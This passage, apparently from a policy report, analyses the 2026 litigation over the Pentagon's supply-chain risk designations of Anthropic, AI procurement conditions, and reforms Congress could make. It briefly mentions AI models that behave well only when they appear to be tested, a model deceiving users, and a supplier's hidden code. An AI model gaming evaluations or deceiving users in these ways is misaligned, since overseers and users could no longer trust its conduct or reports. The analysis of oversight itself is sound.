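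In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit applied *Gould* to a President. Clinton had barred federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, a practice that federal labor law allowed. The court struck down his order as regulation that conflicted with that law. Four years later, in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*, the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that put companies doing business in Burma at a disadvantage when they bid for state contracts. The Court held that the law interfered with the sanctions policy that Congress had entrusted to the President.

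All three rulings against the buyer depended on a federal statute that already dealt with the subject. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so a safety condition currently has little federal law to conflict with. The executive branch has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June, Trump set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*). In September, the White House announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). These arrangements do not displace state law the way a statute can. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump also told the officials drafting a preemption bill to leave states' own procurement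 alone.

Parts of California's plan could still fail in court. *Gould* would be a strong precedent against the state if it refuses to buy from companies that a court has found in breach of a federal law with its own exclusive system of enforcement. *Crosby* would matter if California told a state university to keep using Claude on a Defense Department contract, but it is much less relevant to software for the state's motor vehicle offices.

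### How much a condition can change

A lab that refuses a purchase condition loses only the sale, which matters little to the largest labs. The public-sector sales that Anthropic had hoped for in 2026 were tiny next to its actual revenue. Such a company will accept an inexpensive condition, such as reporting weaker guardrails within seven days, but may decline one that costs more. Delaying a new model for months could cost a lab more than all its government contracts are worth, so a purchasing officer is unlikely to obtain a delay by threatening to buy elsewhere.

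The Bloomberg commentary says AI vendors cannot afford to give up California's market. This is probably true of a software company that sells mainly to state agencies, but doubtful for a lab of Anthropic's size. The companies that depend most on government customers tend to be resellers and defense specialists, and few of them train the most capable models.

A condition could instead influence a lab through larger contractors that resell its model, but the GSA limited this option. Will reported that, under the final clause, duties that flow down from the prime contractor apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this, writing that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship". The change saves small suppliers a lot of paperwork. It may also exempt a lab that hands over a finished model and never sees what the government does with it,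 as Anthropic does with Claude Gov. The prime contractor would still have to tell the government if the guardrails weakened, but it might depend on the lab to report the change, and the lab would have no duty to do so.

Some standards are also much easier to check than others. An agency can see whether a vendor has supplied a model card, and it can give two versions of a model the same dangerous requests and count the refusals. It cannot easily tell whether a developer "intentionally" encoded a judgment during training or made "reasonable efforts" to avoid it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept powerful AI on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. By that measure, the GSA's right to run its own tests is more useful than California's attestations, provided agencies have people who can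 design the tests well. Even good tests may miss a model that behaves well only when it appears to be being tested.

Government purchasing conditions have the least effect on models the government never buys. A lab can build a separate version for agencies and leave its commercial product unchanged. It can also use a powerful model internally for months before selling it to anyone, and many of the worst accidents safety researchers worry about could happen during that time. The GSA's clause does not apply to AI that contractors use only inside their own business.

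Trump's June order asks labs to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. A government could turn this request into a purchase condition by refusing to buy from any lab that skips the assessment. The condition would cover every major model the lab releases, including those no agency wants. It would also invite a challenge based on the vaccine cases. Congress could settle the matter by law, as it did when section 889 extended the ban on Huawei equipment to contractors' private business.

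### A lever that either side can pull

The best argument for purchase conditions is that a public buyer has to set some terms. An agency that asks nothing about safety is still making a choice about how to spend taxpayers' money, and voters can remove the officials responsible. Conditions are also quicker to write than laws, and a lab that dislikes them can keep its policy and sell to someone else. Newsom's order calls procurement one of the most powerful tools governments have "to shape market behavior". The evidence so far supports a more modest claim, that procurement can make companies disclose information and submit to tests.

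The argument against using these tools this way is that whoever holds office decides what safety means. Between autumn 2024 and autumn 2026, federal AI purchasing policy moved from rights and safety to ideological neutrality, then to a proposed ban on refusals, and then to a duty to report weaker guardrails. A lab cannot rebuild its training process each time, so it will probably change its paperwork and leave its models mostly unchanged. The two parties also disagree about what a biased model is. Training that reduces bias by California's standard could look like ideological tuning to a federal official.

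These objections count for less when the condition requires a lab to provide facts. Officials of either party can use a test result or a timely report of a weakened safeguard, and it does little harm if the next administration stops asking for them. The case for exclusion is much weaker. Thayer defended the Defense Department's right to make demands of a "mission-critical AI provider", and a later Secretary could use the same argument to demand stricter safeguards. Anthropic has warned that the D.C. Circuit's decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Companies would face the same risk if they refused a demand for stricter safeguards.

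People who want a reckless lab excluded might therefore prefer to keep the court's broad reading, though they would lose little under Henderson's. The government could still exclude a lab whose poor security exposed agencies to spies, or one that knew its model was deceiving users and hid this. It would probably lose the power to exclude a lab that was honestly mistaken about its model, but an agency can protect itself by not buying the model or by suspending its use.

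## Courts and Congress as checks on the power

Anthropic went to court five days after it received notice of the designations, and 17 days later a judge blocked most of the government's actions against it. But the Defense Department never had to let Claude back into its supply chain, because the designation under Section 4713 stayed in force. The judge had no power over that designation, and the appeals court that did declined to suspend it in April and upheld it on September 25, four days before the Department's deadline for removing Claude. Even if Anthropic had won that day, most contractors would already have replaced its model.

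### Why there were two lawsuits

Section 3252 does not name a special court for challenges to a designation, so suppliers can sue in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions. They can also add constitutional claims. Anthropic sued in San Francisco, where it has its headquarters. The losing side can appeal to the Ninth Circuit and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

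Congress wrote a separate rule, 41 U.S.C. § 1327, for Section 4713. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explained that a company has 60 days after receiving notice of an exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit. No other court may review an action under Section 4713. Hegseth had invoked both statutes, so Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9.

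Sending these cases to one court lets its judges gain experience with classified evidence and keeps agencies from facing conflicting orders from different parts of the country. But a company that goes directly to an appeals court gets one fewer appeal and argues mainly from the record the agency compiled.

The Department's official file in Anthropic's case did not include Michael's March 4 email telling Amodei that a deal was very close. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California admitted the email anyway, because judges can look beyond an agency's file when there are signs of bad faith. Judge Lin said she would have reached the same result without the email, but it is some of the clearest evidence that the Department did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

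Section 1327 may also delay judicial review. It lets a company challenge only a "covered procurement action", and in April the D.C. Circuit was unsure whether Hegseth's determination counted as one. If it did not, the government could declare a company a security risk, and the company could not sue until an agency acted on the declaration. The court decided Anthropic's case on the merits in September, so this problem did not block its challenge.

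### One judge blocks the measures, three judges decline to

Cases like this usually take months, so an excluded company first asks for temporary relief. In a district court, this is a preliminary injunction, an order barring officials from acting until the case is over. In the D.C. Circuit, it is a stay, which suspends the agency's decision.

Lin's March 26 *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) stopped the agencies Anthropic had sued from carrying out Trump's ban. It also stopped the Department from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation, or issuing guidance to carry them out. The government had to report on its compliance by April 6. Anthropic had to post a bond of only $100, although courts can require much more to cover the other side's losses if an injunction turns out to be a mistake.

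Lin delayed her order for seven days, which gave the government time to seek relief from the Ninth Circuit. It appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Davies reissued her removal memo the same day, which Lin's order allowed, so the government may have decided it could tolerate the injunction.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The three judges, including Henderson, who later dissented, weighed the harm to Anthropic against the harm to the military and the public, but did not say who was likely to win.

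The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost revenue from the government if it won. But they considered this harm mostly financial and perhaps modest. Amodei had told the public that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected and had told his staff that Claude was second in the app store, and the court cited both remarks against Anthropic. Whatever an excluded lab says to reassure customers in its first week can therefore weaken its claim that it needs urgent help.

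The judges gave more weight to the government's interests. They wrote that a stay would make the military prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier during a war, a "substantial judicial imposition on military operations". This overstates what Anthropic's request required, because Lin's injunction showed that a court can suspend a designation and still leave the Department free to stop buying Claude. The court's point about contractors was stronger. Without the designation, the Department would have had to remove Claude from their work one contract at a time, and the judges were reluctant to slow its removal in wartime.

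The judges treated Anthropic's free-speech claim as financial too, because the company had not shown that it had stopped speaking. Lin held that losing a constitutional right is itself irreparable harm. Her approach protects an outspoken company better, because under the judges' approach a company that keeps criticizing the government weakens its own case for a stay.

MeriTalk reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the April decision a "resounding victory for military readiness". But the court also agreed to hear the case quickly.

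| Date in 2026 | Court | Event | Days since Anthropic sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Both | Anthropic files its two cases | 0 |
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Lin grants a preliminary injunction | 17 |
| April 2 | Ninth Circuit | The government appeals the injunction | 24 |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | The judges refuse a stay but speed up the case | 30 |
| May 19 | D.C. Circuit | Lawyers argue the case | 71 |
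| August 27 | Northern District of California | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | 171 |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The panel rules for the government, 2–1 | 200 |
| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case | 218 |

Even an expedited case in the D.C. Circuit took more than six months because briefing continued after the argument. Two days after the argument, the judges asked for more briefs. In June the Department reaffirmed its decision, and Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision. The court combined the cases and ordered another round of briefs that lasted until August. Reconsidering a decision during a lawsuit may give the company a fair hearing, but it can also prolong the case while the exclusion remains in force.

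### August and September

Lin's August ruling granted Anthropic vacatur and a permanent injunction. Vacatur cancels an agency's decision, as if officials had never made it. A permanent injunction orders officials not to carry out or repeat the unlawful conduct.

The government asked the judge to send the designation back to the Department for corrections and leave it in force meanwhile, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's listing. She refused because the Department's errors in Hesai's case were only procedural, whereas Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. The government also could not identify any harm from the five months under her preliminary injunction. This is decent evidence that the government-wide ban and the boycott were unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about whether Claude needed to be kept out of military systems, because the other designation kept it out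 during those months.

Lin found that canceling the designation would not have been enough, because agencies could have resumed enforcing Trump's order. Trump was not a defendant, so her injunction targeted the agencies that would carry out his instructions. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction for seven days.

Lin found that Anthropic had not made its case that no statute or constitutional power allowed a President to order every agency to stop using a company's products. She held the ban unlawful because it was retaliation and because the company had no chance to respond. She did not decide whether a President could issue a similar order for other reasons and with a fair procedure, which could matter to the next lab that faces a ban.

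After the ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The post was legally correct, though it sounded like defiance of a federal judge, because the designation under Section 4713 was still in force and Lin could not review it. A contractor that had read only the headlines about Anthropic's victory could easily have broken the ban.

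On September 25, the D.C. Circuit denied both of Anthropic's petitions, which left that designation in place.

### What the government has barred

According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the September ruling supports limits on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

| Measure | Latest ruling | Practical effect |
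|---|---|---|
| Section 4713 designation | D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25 | The Department can refuse to buy Claude and bar contractors from using it on Department work |
| Section 3252 designation | Lin held it unlawful on August 27 | The Department cannot rely on it |
| Hegseth's secondary boycott | Lin held it unlawful on August 27 | Contractors can deal with Anthropic in their other business |
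| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin held on August 27 that agencies could not lawfully carry it out | Civilian agencies can buy Claude, but do not have to |

The last row is hard to enforce. An agency may stop using Claude because another model is cheaper or better, and Lin's ruling allows that. An official who still wants to please the President can give the same reason, and Anthropic would have to prove it false.

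The Department's exclusion also has limits. In April the D.C. Circuit observed that the Department had not stopped contractors from using Claude on work for anyone else. The September ruling did not clarify how the ban applies to shared code and general office tools.

### The appeals still open

The full D.C. Circuit will rehear the case only if a majority of its active judges vote to do so. Anthropic argues in its petition that the case raises "questions of exceptional importance" and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions, according to Bot Mutiny. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, and Morse chose ones in which the full court stepped in. Still, a dissent helps a petition, and Henderson called the designation "a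 spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, Bloomberg Government reported.

A vote to rehear the case would not itself lift the designation. The full court would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but that judgment only rejected Anthropic's challenge, so Hegseth's decision would remain in force unless the court also stayed it. A new round of briefs and argument could easily run well into 2027.

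The government's Ninth Circuit appeal may never produce a ruling on the main questions. When Lin ruled in August, the Ninth Circuit had already paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit decided its case. The appeal also challenges the March injunction, which a permanent injunction would normally replace. To overturn the August ruling, the government would need to appeal it separately. Winning that appeal would change little for defense contractors, who already cannot use Claude on Department work. It would matter more to civilian agencies, because Trump's ban could take effect again.

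### Checks outside the courts

Section 3252 does not give the supplier a hearing, and Congress made itself the main check on its use. But Lin noted that when the Department's March letters left out the required explanation of milder measures, Congress did not ask for it.

The committees could have demanded the missing explanation, held hearings or threatened the Department's budget. But the President's party controlled both houses in 2026, and the minority party can do little with the information in a notice. The notice was more useful in court, where Lin counted the missing explanation as one of the Department's legal errors.

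The Department has to review its Section 4713 determination every year, so the first review is due by March 2027. A review can be useful when circumstances change, for instance if a lab replaces its usage policy or a war ends. But it is a weak check on a decision that was wrong from the start, because the reviewer is the official who made the decision or a successor under the same President. The Department reconsidered the determination in June and did not change the result.

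Congress ruled out bid protests over actions under Section 4713, and over Section 3252 exclusions when officials limit disclosure. Protests would be a quicker remedy, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, usually decides them within 100 days, and a timely protest normally pauses the contract in the meantime. Congress had good reason for this, since a protest could delay the contract to replace a supplier that really was compromised. Even without the restriction, a lab that reaches the military through another company's product would have trouble, because subcontractors generally cannot file protests.

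An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can demand documents and interview officials without waiting for a lawsuit. The Defense Department's inspector general could ask why Michael assessed the risk of a company he was negotiating with, and whether anyone considered a milder measure. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and they often take many months to investigate. The Defense Secretary can also block an inquiry to protect certain national security information, as long as Congress is told. Inspectors general have also been less secure in their independence since January 2025, when Trump dismissed the Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not give them their jobs back.

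### What Congress could change

Congress usually revises these powers through the annual defense authorization act. It could use the next one to restore the safeguards it removed from Section 3252 in December 2024.

Congress's most useful change would probably be to state in Section 4713 that a supplier's openly disclosed limits on how customers may use its product are not, by themselves, a supply-chain risk. That would have removed the Department's main ground for excluding Anthropic. It would hardly reduce the government's speed or secrecy, because an agency that dislikes the limits can stop buying the product. However, the Department would have to use ordinary contract terms to remove such a product from its contractors' work, which takes longer.

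Congress could go further and require hostile or deceptive intent, which Henderson read the statute as already requiring. This would also protect a lab whose model refuses a lawful request by accident. The new definition would also have to cover outsiders who exploit an honest maker's product, and software that openly sends users' data to its maker, to keep the protection Congress wanted.

The emergency procedure needs a different fix. The law could require an agency head who claims urgency to state in writing what harm would occur during the 30-day response period, and to send the supplier the unclassified evidence within a week. The exclusion could lapse after 60 days unless the agency had considered the supplier's response. Under these rules, Anthropic would have received Michael's memorandum by about March 11, 2026, and could have told the Department directly that it could not switch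 off a deployed model. Hegseth would also have had to explain why a department that planned to use Claude for up to six more months could not wait for a reply.

These rules would still let an agency act on the first day. Their main drawback is that a hostile supplier can learn what investigators know even from unclassified evidence. If a company might destroy evidence or activate hidden code, a judge could approve a longer delay in private, much as judges approve secret search warrants. Getting that approval would add some work in the cases where speed matters most, but probably hours or days rather than months.

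A rule barring contract negotiators from assessing the supplier's security risk would have disqualified Michael. Congress could also restore the intelligence assessment it dropped from Section 3252 in 2024 and add the same requirement to Section 4713. Intelligence staff may know less about AI than Michael's office does, so they would need technical help, and a careful assessment might take weeks. In an emergency, they could give a short opinion first and a full one later. A Secretary who had already made up his mind could still blacklist the supplier, but he would have to overrule the assessor or find one willing to agree.

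A company also needs a court that can help in time. When the government opposed Anthropic's request for a stay, it suggested that Section 1327 does not allow the D.C. Circuit to grant stays. The judges refused the stay anyway, so they did not have to settle that question. If the government is right, an excluded lab has to wait for a final decision, however weak the case against it. Congress could expressly allow stays and require the court to decide within, say, 90 days. Anthropic would then have had an answer in June, more than three months before the removal deadline. Judges might leave a dangerous product in place or rush a difficult question, but they could limit both risks by suspending an exclusion only for less sensitive work, such as a contractor's office software.

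None of these changes would settle what the military may do with AI. Congress has mostly asked for information about that. The defense act for 2024 requires the Department to tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the weapons it approves and deploys. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it is the Department's own policy and the Department can change it. An "any lawful use" clause therefore leaves much of the decision about autonomous weapons to the Department.

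Surveillance is easier to legislate about. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. It would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many of the personal records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. If it had become law, many of the purchases that worried Amodei would have been illegal, and an "any lawful use" clause would have excluded them without Anthropic having to insist. The law would also have hampered intelligence agencies, because commercial data can help them find foreign spies quickly, and getting a court order takes time and evidence they may not yet have.

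A law like that would also meet the government's most principled objection to Anthropic's limits. Thayer argued in the D.C. Circuit that officials who answer to the President and the public should make decisions about war, rather than a vendor. Members of Congress also answer to the public, and their limits would bind every lab's military customers, including those of labs that had never asked for limits. Autonomous weapons are harder to regulate this way, because Amodei objected partly on the grounds that current models are unreliable. A permanent ban could outlast that problem, so Congress might do better to require specific tests before the Department lets a model choose and attack targets alone. Testing would delay a new weapon, perhaps when an enemy already has one, but it would also show commanders whether they could rely on the weapon.
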